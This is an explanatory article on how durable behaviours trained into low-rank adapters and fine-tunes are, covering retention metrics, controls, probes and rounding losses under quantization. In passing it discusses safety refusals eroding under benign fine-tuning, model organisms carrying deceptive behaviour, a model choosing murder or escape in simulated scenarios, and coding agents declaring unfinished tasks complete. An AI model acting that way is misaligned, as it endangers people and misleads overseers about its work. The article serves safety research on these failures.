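# How durable are behaviours trained into low-rank adapters and small fine-tunes?

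## Adapters, full fine-tuning and what happens to a model after training

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned general skills from a large body of text. Developers use it to install particular behaviours, such as writing in a house style or refusing to help with a crime. They can train every number in the model, or leave those numbers fixed and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Either way, someone often compresses the model, combines it with other models or adapters, or trains it further before people use it, and each of these changes can weaken the fine-tuned behaviour.

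Suppose a company trains an adapter that makes an openly available model refuse harmful requests. It adds the adapter's changes to the model's own weights (the numbers that training sets) so that it can distribute one ordinary model. It then stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. An insurer takes this model, attaches its own adapter for drafting claim letters, and some months later trains it further on new letters. The model now answers a question it refused at the start.

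Any of these steps could have caused the loss of refusals. The refusal training may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid it. The insurer's adapter may push the model towards compliance on inputs that used to trigger a refusal. Or the later training may have gradually removed the refusals, although none of the claim letters had anything to do with crime. Testing only the first and last models would not show which explanation is correct.

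The company's first step resembles published methods. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) presents refusal training in an adapter as a "safety patch" that a developer can plug into an existing model. The training can be simple. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses harmful questions paired with refusals.

### What a low-rank adapter adds

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping W fixed, or "frozen", and learning an addition to it. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and in its usual form the layer works with the matrix

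W′ = W + sBA, where s = α/r.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k, and the constant α, which sets the strength of the addition.

The adapter first multiplies the input x by A, which gives r numbers, each measuring how far x points in one direction. It then multiplies those numbers by B to get a vector of length d, which the layer scales by s and adds to Wx. A rank-1 adapter can therefore respond to only one direction in the input, and only by adding more or less of the same output vector. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen pairs of input direction and output vector for each weight matrix it adapts.

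Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model with its new adapter behaves exactly as it did without one. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives these gradients.

Dividing by r keeps the size of the addition from growing with the rank. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of when adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning, this makes the start of training look the same at every rank. The cloud provider AWS offers ranks from 8 to 128 and describes an α of twice the rank, or s = 2, as typical.

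For a matrix of m by n, an adapter of rank r trains mr + rn numbers instead of mn (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, for example, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full count.

The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and nearly all of its entries are usually nonzero. An adapter with only 131,072 numbers can therefore shift all 16.8 million weights, each by a tiny amount, though the low rank restricts the pattern of these shifts.

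### Full fine-tuning, and the kinds of training

Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and may change all of them. The update is the weights after training minus the weights before, and it has the same shape as W and no limit on its rank. For an adapter, the update is the product sBA. In principle, raising an adapter's rank brings it closer to full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues point out that adapters on every matrix, each with the same rank as its matrix, can express roughly what full fine-tuning can.

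The choice of which weights to train is separate from the choice of training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

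All three work with an adapter or with full fine-tuning. A comparison between adapter training and full fine-tuning therefore isolates the effect of which weights are trained only if both use the same data and learning method. Even then, using the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, does not make the comparison equal. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

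### Why developers use adapters

The most immediate reason to train an adapter instead of the whole model is memory. Common training methods store several running statistics for every weight they train, often at higher precision than the weights themselves. Freezing the base model eliminates nearly all of these statistics. Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

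Adapters reduce storage far more. A full copy of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes, while a rank-4 adapter on two kinds of matrix in each layer takes about 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred customized versions would take 35 terabytes as separate models, but about 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred adapters.

Adapters this small are also easy to swap. The chip maker NVIDIA describes systems that keep one base model in memory and load the adapter needed for each request, so a business can offer each customer a personalized model. The insurer in the example might be one of hundreds of customers sharing a machine.

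### Serving beside the base, folding in and merging

A developer can serve a finished adapter beside the base model, keeping it in a separate file and computing its contribution alongside the base's at every step. Neither set of weights changes, so removing the adapter restores the original model, but running the adapter requires extra computation. Tran and Yu (2026), who built *EpiLoRA* to reduce this overhead, measured it on a model with 8 billion weights that handled one request at a time. With widely used serving software, a single rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time when the base weights were in a 16-bit format and 43% when they were in a 4-bit one. The adapter's computation time hardly changes when the base runs faster, so its share of the total rises.

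To avoid the delay, the developer can fold the adapter into the base model by computing W + sBA once, storing the sum in place of W and discarding the adapter. The result is an ordinary model of the original size, and nothing in its file marks which part came from the adapter. Because its weights now differ from the base model's, it can no longer share a base with other tenants.

Merging combines the updates of two or more fine-tunes into one model, without further training. In the simplest version, which *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) sets out, the developer adds the updates together after multiplying each by a chosen weight λ:

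combined update = λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …

Here ΔW₁ might be the refusal adapter's update and ΔW₂ the insurer's. If λ₁ is 0.3, the refusal update is added at 30% of its trained strength. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, both updates are added at full strength but can still interfere with each other. More elaborate rules, such as those in Hugging Face's *Model merging*, discard some of the changes or resolve sign conflicts before adding the rest.

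Developers use "merging" for both operations. In Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the guide to a popular software library for adapters, `merge_and_unload` folds one adapter into its base model, while `add_weighted_adapter` combines several adapters into a new one. Folding in one adapter introduces no error except rounding, but combining several can damage a behaviour even without rounding, because more than one update then acts on the same inputs.

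Folding in also affects which weights later training changes. While the refusal adapter is still separate, a developer can keep training it (a continued adapter), and every step changes the weights that hold the refusals. After folding it in, the developer can train a new adapter on top (a fresh adapter) while the weights that hold the refusals stay frozen. Some methods alternate between training and folding in. He and colleagues describe one, ReLoRA, that trains an adapter, folds it in, starts another from scratch and repeats the cycle, so that a series of low-rank updates adds up to one of higher rank.

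### Number formats and rounding steps

A computer stores a weight in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only certain values. The rounding step is the distance between one of these values and the next. A weight that falls between two of them is rounded to one or the other, usually the nearer.

Developers commonly keep model weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent, which sets a number's rough size, and 7 for the fraction, which sets its exact place within that range. *Comparing bfloat16 range and precision to other 16-bit numbers* (2018) shows that the next value BF16 can store after 1 is 1.0078125. The gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Higham's *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) lists 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as consecutive values, so the gap doubles from 256 to 512 at 65,536.

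Weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the steps between their possible BF16 values are small too. For a weight near 0.02, the step is about 0.00012. If an update adds 0.00005, the sum is less than half a step from the old value, and rounding restores that value exactly. Adding 0.0001 would instead move the weight to the next value, a slightly larger change than the update specified. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) gives the general rule that a change must reach about 0.2% to 0.4% of a BF16 weight's size to survive. The paper writes the stored model as Q(W + sBA), where Q is rounding to the chosen format. Ordinary adapter training optimizes W + sBA and never tests the rounded version.

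Quantization means storing weights on a much coarser grid to save memory. NVIDIA reports that it shrank its model Nemotron 3 Ultra from 1,121 gigabytes in BF16 to 352 gigabytes, mostly by using a 4-bit format called NVFP4, while keeping the more sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* explains that each weight gets one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or the negative of one of these, and that the hardware multiplies every block of 16 weights by a shared scale.

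In a block whose scale is 0.01, weights can be 0.015, 0.02 or 0.03, but nothing in between. To change a stored weight of 0.02, an update must lower it by at least 0.0025 or raise it by at least 0.005, roughly 40 to 80 times the change needed in BF16.

The weights' starting point also matters. If a developer folds an adapter into a base model that is already in 4 bits, every weight starts exactly on a grid value, and the update alone has to move it as far as the midpoint between two values. The company in the example folded the adapter in first and quantized afterwards. Its weights lay at various points between the 4-bit values, so even a small update could push a weight across a midpoint if it was already close. Quantizing afterwards also changes the base model's own weights, which can alter a behaviour in ways unrelated to the size of the update.

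### Fragile or protective?

Two opposite expectations about adapters both seem reasonable at first. One is that a behaviour in an adapter must be fragile, because its update is often so small that rounding can erase it, and because it occupies a few directions that a later update might overwrite. Developers could make the update larger, but Sandha and colleagues argue that larger updates tend to have wider effects that are hard to predict or check.

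The other expectation is that adapters protect what a model has already learned, because they leave the base weights untouched and their low rank limits how many ways the model can change. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) names the frozen base as the best current explanation of why models trained this way retain earlier tasks. But Shuttleworth and colleagues report that adapters can also introduce strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that interfere with older abilities.

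These expectations concern different questions, which discussions of "forgetting" often run together:

- Does a behaviour that an adapter installed survive later changes to the model?
- Does an adapter that someone trains later damage behaviour that the base model already has?

The first question is whether a behaviour trained into an adapter survives, and the second is whether training an adapter weakens behaviour the model already had. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) includes a test of the first. The experimenters froze an adapter trained to stop a model from following cues in its prompt, trained a fresh adapter on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples, and checked whether the model started following cues again. The study of sequential fine-tuning addresses the second question, so a good result there does not show that refusals trained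 into an adapter will last.

Freezing the base model preserves its weights but not necessarily its behaviour, because the user gets the combined output of the base and the adapter. An insurer's adapter, for example, can cancel the signal for refusal without changing any of the weights that produce it. Removing the adapter would bring the refusals back, which is an advantage over full fine-tuning, but users go without them until then.

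## How to test whether a trained behaviour has survived

A refusal rate measured only on the finished product does not show whether refusal training survived. If the insurer's model refuses 66% of harmful requests, the training may have lost part of its effect, or the rate may never have been higher. A high score straight after training does not show that the behaviour will last. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that two training recipes can look equivalent when a developer hands over the model and still differ substantially once someone adapts it.

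### Three measurements and a control

To find out what happened, a developer needs scores for four models, all on the same prompts and with the same grader:

1. the model before the install, whose score is the floor
2. the model just after the install
3. the installed model after the later change, such as quantization or the insurer's training
4. the control, which is the model from step 1 after the same later change.

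The control shows what the later change does to a model that never had the behaviour. Without the control, a general effect of the change looks like a loss of the trained behaviour.

Each of the four also needs a score for general ability. Researchers have often left this out when building model organisms, which are models with a deliberately installed unwanted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism must stay about as capable as its base, because a model that has lost its general abilities reveals little about how capable models behave. According to the paper, two earlier projects, *Auditing Hidden Objectives* and *Model Organism Lottery*, reported how often the behaviour appeared but nothing about the model's knowledge or chat ability.

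### The retention formula

Retention is the share of the installed behaviour that remains:

retention = (after − floor) / (installed − floor)

A retention of 1 means that the full effect of the training remains, and 0 means that the model's score is back to what it was before the training. The formula also works when the training was meant to lower a score, since both differences are then negative and the signs cancel.

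Suppose the company's model refuses 30% of harmful test requests before the refusal adapter, 90% with it, and 66% after the insurer's training. Retention is (66 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.6. If the company decided beforehand that it needed at least 0.8, the refusal training has failed the test.

Now the company gives the original model, without the refusal adapter, the same training on claim letters. Its refusal rate falls from 30% to 6%. To subtract this drift, the company replaces the old floor in the top half of the formula with the control's new score:

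adjusted retention = (after − control after) / (installed − floor)

This gives (66 − 6) / (90 − 30) = 1. The refusal adapter added 60 percentage points before the insurer's training and still adds 60 now, so by this measure its effect has not shrunk. The correction can also lower the result. If many of the claim letters had been rejections, the control might have risen to 42%, and the adjusted retention would have been (66 − 42) / 60 = 0.4.

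The company needs both the plain score and the adjusted one. The plain score describes users' risk, because they get a model that refuses 66% of harmful requests whatever happened to the control. The adjusted score helps explain the fall in refusals. If the insurer's training lowers refusals in every model, a more durable refusal adapter is unlikely to fix the whole problem, and the company should look at the insurer's training data.

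Retention becomes unstable when the original training had little effect, because the formula then divides by a small number. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, which uses the same definition for merged adapters, sets a small positive minimum for the denominator. This prevents division by zero, but a gap of two or three points is still mostly noise, and it is better to report the raw scores then.

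### A study in which the control changed the verdict

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* provides a real example. A cue here is a hint with no valid evidence behind it, such as "I believe the answer is B". The experimenters measured how often a cue for a wrong option made a model switch to that option on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly without the cue. They then trained adapters to reduce this switching, using four methods on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three random seeds for each.

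The experimenters then fine-tuned the model on benign data for 125 steps, training a fresh adapter on top of the frozen one. They also gave the original model the same 125 steps. They calculated the relapse share, the fraction of the improvement that disappeared (1 minus retention). The results for Gemma follow.

| Model | Cue following, before and after the 125 steps | Relapse share | Relapse share minus the control's rise |
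|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (control) | 0.490 → 0.589 | – | – |
| Trained to match answers (BCT) | 0.116 → 0.185 | 0.187 | −0.079 |
| Trained to match internal activations (ACT) | 0.241 → 0.330 | 0.355 | −0.044 |
| Trained to match attention patterns (AttCT) | 0.257 → 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.026 |
| Trained to match answer rates (RMCT) | 0.091 → 0.199 | 0.269 | 0.020 |

A short and harmless round of later training raised cue following by about 10 points even in the original model. Once the experimenters subtracted that rise, no method on Gemma showed a relapse distinguishable from zero, given the variation between seeds. The later training seems to have made all the models more suggestible, while the adapters still removed about as much cue following as before. Without the subtraction, the training would appear to have undone between a fifth and almost half of the improvement.

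On Llama, the unadjusted shares were larger, from 0.294 to 0.666. After subtraction, the largest was 0.162, for ACT. This share was positive in all three seeds, but its 95% interval included zero, so a modest real loss is possible.

The adjusted figures warrant caution because the experimenters did not plan the subtraction in advance and ran the control only once, so its seed noise is unknown. The benign training data also came from the same file as some of the instruction data used in BCT, which may have favoured that method.

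The conclusion can also depend on the scale used to measure the change. On Llama, RMCT had reduced cue following to 0.042, and it then rose to 0.192. The original model, which served as the control, went from 0.555 to 0.699. Both rose by about 15 points, so subtracting one rise from the other leaves almost no difference. But the trained model's rate more than quadrupled, while the control's grew by about a quarter. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1, the trained model's rise was 2.8 times the control's. Neither scale is correct in general, so a developer should choose one before seeing the results and be wary of any conclusion that holds on only one of them.

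Part of what looks like an installed behaviour can come from fine-tuning itself, so the choice of floor matters. In the same study, the experimenters fine-tuned models on the same answers and instruction data as BCT but removed the cues, so the training contained no examples of resisting them. This achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in cue following on Gemma, but increased cue following on Llama. A developer who wants to know how long the refusal examples themselves keep working could use a floor model that had the same fine-tuning without those examples.

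### Behaviour kept against capability kept

Retention alone does not show whether further training removed only the behaviour or damaged the whole model. Suppose two refusal adapters both end at a retention of 0.5 after further training. One model still does everything else as well as before, so its refusal behaviour was fragile. The other has also lost half of its general ability and writes muddled answers. Its refusal behaviour counts as durable, because the training could not remove it and leave a usable model. Setting every weight to zero would remove any behaviour, however firmly it was installed.

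A developer can tell these cases apart by saving the model at several points during the later training and plotting each saved version on a graph, with the share of general ability kept on the horizontal axis and the share of the behaviour kept on the vertical axis. Every run starts at the top right, where both shares are 1. If the line drops straight down from there, the behaviour is fragile, because the model is losing it while keeping its general ability. If the line slopes down to the left, the model is losing both together.

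The best possible result for a behaviour on this graph is the diagonal from the top right to the bottom left, because anyone can reach any point on it by splitting requests between the installed model and a broken one that does nothing useful. Sending half of all requests to each, for example, would halve both the behaviour and the ability. The area under the curve therefore runs from 0, for a behaviour that anyone can remove without losing any ability, to 0.5. This number makes it possible to compare two installs even if the later training damaged one model more than the other.

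Ability can also rise while a behaviour fades, as de la Fuente and Conmy found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). They started with a released version of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Its fine-tuning had reduced how often it chose murder or escape in simulated scenarios, but had also lowered its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They trained it further on its own answers to generic prompts. Its GPQA score recovered, but at the worst point the model had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour. A developer who tracked only ability would have missed this loss.

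The position of the curve depends on which abilities the developer tests. De la Fuente and Conmy note that GPQA covers only one aspect of capability, and that reasoning could remain impaired on prompts close to the trained behaviour. For a refusal adapter, the most informative ability test may be harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because a science test would not detect that the model refuses those too.

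The curve also matters to researchers who test methods on model organisms. Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning audits may erase the deceptive behaviour they were meant to reveal, creating an illusion of success.

### Erased, or no longer expressed

A model that stops refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them internally but no longer act on the distinction. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the first requires teaching the model the distinction again, while the second only requires restoring the link between the distinction and the model's answers.

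In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, separately from whether they refuse them. A linear probe takes the numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position in the text, forms a weighted sum of them and compares it with a threshold. The researchers fitted probes on eight chat models, choosing the weights that best separated harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. Keeping the probes unchanged tests whether the information can still be read in the same way, whereas refitting them to each version would show only that it was still there in some form.

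All the later training used benign datasets: two of general instructions, one of coding instructions, one of school mathematics and one of medical exam questions. Of the 138 versions, 120 came from training rank-16 adapters on all eight models, with three seeds per dataset. The other 18 came from full fine-tuning of just two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the general and coding instructions. Every run lasted 200 steps. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

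The researchers read the probes at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and marks the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second position.

The distinction between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, survived in every version. A randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. The distance between the two groups, relative to their spread, stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original value. Both results held even for an adapter version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

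At the end of the template, the harmful and harmless requests moved closer together. Versions that became more compliant kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 in the others. The harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer drifted furthest. Across all 138 versions, the more compliance rose, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87).

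Full fine-tuning produced the same pattern more strongly. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance rose from 0.7% to 34–59% with adapters trained on instruction data, and to 54–84% with full fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, it reached 23–34% with adapters and 41–71% with full fine-tuning. Separation at the end of the template was also lower after full fine-tuning, while separation at the end of the request stayed close to its original value. Cao and colleagues used only one training recipe for each method, so the gap in compliance may partly reflect their choice of learning rates. The experiment also measured damage to refusals that the base models already had, so it does not show how well refusals last when an adapter installs them.

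If a probe can still read harmfulness, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Cao and colleagues also note that harmfulness is readable in base models, before any refusal training. The signal at the end of the request may therefore never have depended on that training, and might survive even if the training's effects were completely gone. Refusal training probably adds the link between this signal and the answer, and that link appears to weaken. The researchers did not test whether the surviving signal could help to restore refusals.

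The probes' near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test set, in which harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the more compliant versions kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template. The signal at the end of the request was still better preserved than the one at the end of the template, but it was no longer fully intact.

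The template reading is still useful, and it needs no generated answers or grader. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, it had fallen to a median of half its original value after 25 steps, when compliance had risen by 9 points out of an eventual 22. It can rank fine-tunes of one model by how much their refusals have weakened, but its level cannot be compared between models.

The same distinction applies to unwanted behaviours that training was supposed to remove. In the consistency-training study, training reduced the effect of cues, but the model still used the few attention heads that carried them to the answer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. When the experimenters reset those heads after training to the values they have without a cue, this corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers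 corrected at most 12%.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to rely on a single training run. In the refusal study, three seeds of the same model and dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as many as 26. Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on coding instructions, complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of harmful requests depending on the seed, and a study with only one seed could have reported any of these figures. The 88% loss in Qwen3-32B comes from one seed, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat it as strong evidence of the direction of the effect but not as a precise estimate.

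A grader that was accurate before the later change may be inaccurate after it, because fine-tuning alters how a model phrases its answers. The consistency-training researchers at first scored the most probable letter at the start of the answer, without generating the answer. But Llama often began with a bracket, as in "(B)", which this method missed. The score disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original model and 19.7% for one of the trained models, and this alone made cue following appear to rise. For the relapse test, the researchers scored generated answers instead.

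Language-model graders have a similar problem. The two that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7% of answers from the seven main models and their adapter versions, but on only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which had made the answers less fluent. The researchers left one reasoning model out of their main results. After instruction training, it had almost stopped reasoning before it answered, so the graders would have compared two different kinds of text.

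Settings can differ slightly when a developer scores the floor one month and the changed model the next. Some prompts in the cue study contained several worked examples, and the models answered each example before reaching the real question. With a limit of 16 tokens, the scorer picked up the wrong answer. Raising the limit to 128 tokens and correcting the scoring rule lowered the original Gemma's average on untrained types of cue from 0.596 to 0.546, but changed the trained models' scores by at most 0.034. Mixing the two procedures would have changed the floor by five points with no change in the model. The simplest safeguard is to score all four models in one session. If that is impossible, the developer should score the installed model again just before the later change and check that the result matches the earlier one.

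Averages can hide a serious loss. On Llama, BCT left the average rate of cue following unchanged at 0.421 across five types of cue not used in training, but following of a planted earlier answer fell from 0.751 to 0.580 and following of a misleading argument rose from 0.509 to 0.743. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* recommends reporting the lowest retention on any task alongside the average, because a merged model that can still do mathematics but no longer refuses harmful requests is unacceptable even if its average is high. For refusals, this means reporting a separate score for each kind of harmful request.

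The last error is to test the adapter while it is separate from its base model and then ship a version with the adapter folded into the model's weights. In the consistency-training study, researchers compared the two forms for 51 trained adapters on 3,406 prompts. They decided in advance to accept a folded model if at least 99% of its answers matched and none of its three main scores moved by more than 0.02. Only three of the 51 passed. Most of the scores moved little, but RMCT on Gemma lost part of its effect, and cue following on untrained types of cue was 0.059 higher after folding. The researchers went back to unfolded adapters for nearly all their results, which makes sense in a study of training methods, but a company that distributes a folded model has to test that version.

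## Folding an adapter into weights stored at low precision

When a developer folds a single adapter into a model, how much of the adapter is lost to rounding depends largely on where the base weights start. A released model's weights, whether in BF16 or 4 bits, are all values that its storage format can hold. If the developer saves the folded model in the same format, every weight therefore starts exactly on one of the values it can be rounded to.

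### The half-step condition

Call the stored weight w, its two neighbours on the grid w⁻ and w⁺, and the adapter's change to it δ. As *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) sets out, rounding to the nearest value returns exactly w whenever

−(w − w⁻)/2 < δ < (w⁺ − w)/2.

A change therefore has to reach half the distance to the next value in its direction. If it falls short, none of it remains.

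The BF16 value nearest to 0.1, for example, is 0.10009766, and half the gap to the next value up is 0.00024414. If the adapter adds 0.0002 to a weight stored at 0.10009766, the sum rounds back to 0.10009766. If it adds 0.0003, the sum rounds to the next value, 0.10058594. In the earlier NVFP4 example, the weight needed a change roughly 40 to 80 times as large as in BF16 to round to a different value.

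The gap between neighbouring BF16 values grows with the size of the weight, so a change that alters a small weight can be lost to rounding in a large one, regardless of how much it helps the model. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calculates that a change of 0.00001 cannot alter any BF16 weight above about 0.004. In the part of the SmolVLA model that produces the robot's actions, 88% of the weights are larger than that.

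These losses don't average out over millions of weights, because all the weights start on the grid and a change of 1.5% of a step is too small to move any of them to another grid value. If the base weights lay at random points between grid values, the same change would push about 1.5% of them across a midpoint. Each of those would move by a full step, so the average change would be right.

### What survived in a 120-billion-weight model

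Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI measured this loss in November 2026 on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights. To stop the model from repeating steps that had already failed and from declaring unfinished tasks complete, they trained a rank-32 adapter on excerpts from successful coding sessions. They wanted to change as little else as possible, so they used a very low learning rate and went through the data only once.

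The median entry of the resulting update was 1.5% of a BF16 rounding step, and only 2.6% of the entries reached half a step. The researchers measured how much of the update survived by dividing the norm of the change in the stored weights by the norm of the trained update, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In BF16 the ratio was 34%. It was this high because the few entries that survived were the largest ones, and rounding moved each of them by a full step.

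The 34% overstates how much of the trained update was left, because the surviving change pointed in a different direction. Its cosine similarity to the update was about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Multiplying 34% by 0.26 gives the size of the change in the trained direction, about 9% of the update's size.

NVIDIA also offers a smaller release of the same model that mixes two formats. Its attention and Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in two different ways, use FP8, an 8-bit format with steps 16 times as coarse as BF16's. Its shared experts, blocks of weights that process every token, use NVFP4, a 4-bit format. When the researchers folded the same adapter into this release, the FP8 matrices kept 8% to 12% of the update's norm and the 4-bit experts kept none. Across all the adapted weights, 7% remained. Even a learning rate about 140 times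 as high would have changed only about 0.1% of the 4-bit values.

Sandha and colleagues then compared this adapter, whose training accounted for the rounding, with a plain one trained on the same data in the same order. They folded each into the BF16 model and tested the results on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and on fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified).

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | Sessions with a repeated failed step |
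|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.3 | 71.1 | 45% |
| Plain adapter, folded in | 63.5 | 70.5 | 38% |
| Adapter trained through the rounding | 69.1 | 72.3 | 37% |

Both folded adapters kept 34% of their norm and had the same cosine, but only one improved the benchmark scores. The researchers conclude that folding removed most of the plain adapter's gain. The table does not establish this, because they report no score for that adapter before folding.

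The plain training run also differed in leaving out a simulation of the serving software's 8-bit attention arithmetic, and in tests on a smaller model this omission alone removed more than half of an adapter's gain. The researchers had chosen which checkpoint to release partly by its Terminal-Bench score, which biases this comparison in the released model's favour. The plain adapter still kept some of its effect, since repeated steps became about as rare as in the released model. Abacus.AI sells AI models and published the two it trained with its method, so an independent replication would be valuable. The measurements of the weights are easier to trust, because they follow from arithmetic on released files.

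### Why the training loss does not reveal the problem

Ordinary adapter training never tests the rounded weights, so the loss can fall steadily while the weights the developer will store remain identical to the base model's. Exporting the folded model produces no error, and it loads and runs normally.

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines a similar undetected problem in reinforcement learning. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and sends a BF16 copy to the program that generates the answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, a training step typically changed only 0.4% to 0.5% of the BF16 weights. In one logic-puzzle experiment, a single step raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the BF16 copy stayed at 0.19 for three steps. The standard check compares the probabilities that the two programs assign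 to an answer. It did not detect the gap because both programs computed those probabilities from the rounded weights.

When training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, small changes accumulate there until they are large enough to change the BF16 value, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A developer usually folds in an adapter only once, at the end, so rounding discards any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent low-precision values.

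Full fine-tuning can also lose small changes when weights are stored at low precision. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compared released BF16 models with the models they started from. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights that had gone through reinforcement learning or preference training, between 26% and 79% of the weights were identical to those in the starting models. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports a related effect in models whose weights take only three values, where exporting through BF16 can reverse most of the changes made at a low learning rate. Whether a change survives depends on its size at each weight, whether an adapter or full fine-tuning produced it.

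A developer can check whether folding has erased the adapter's effect entirely by counting the stored values that differ between the base and folded models. If none differ, the adapter has had no effect. Finding some differences doesn't guarantee that the trained behaviour survived, so it still needs testing.

### When folding in restores the base model

Folding an adapter into a 4-bit model means converting the stored values back to ordinary numbers, adding sBA, and quantizing the sum again. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Llama-3.1-8B in NVFP4 scored 49.2% without an adapter and 93.0% with one running beside it. Folding the adapter in with ordinary rounding lowered the score to 55.6%. Retention was (55.6 − 49.2) / (93.0 − 49.2), or about 15%.

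This adapter was not unusually small, since its learning rate was about 80 times the one Sandha and colleagues used. Still, the median entry of its update in the sampled matrices covered only 1.8% of the distance to the nearest 4-bit midpoint. NVFP4 thresholds are roughly 40 to 80 times those of BF16, so such an entry would be about as large as a BF16 half-step, and an adapter of this size would probably keep much of its update in a BF16 model. Severe losses in BF16 seem to be a problem for deliberately small updates, while in NVFP4 they affect ordinary adapters too.

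The result also depends on the quantizer. The simplest sets each block's scale from its largest weight and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. A second, labelled MSE below, searches for the scale that gives the smallest squared error. AWQ uses sample texts to find the inputs that matter most and rescales them before rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. The table shows how much of its gain each adapter retains. AGNews is a task in which the model sorts news stories by topic.

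| Model and format | Task | Nearest | MSE | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 15% | 13% | 13% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | AGNews | 24% | 24% | 24% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | −1% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 96% | 3% | 101% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | AGNews | 86% | 9% | 86% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 94% | −10% | 94% | 98% |

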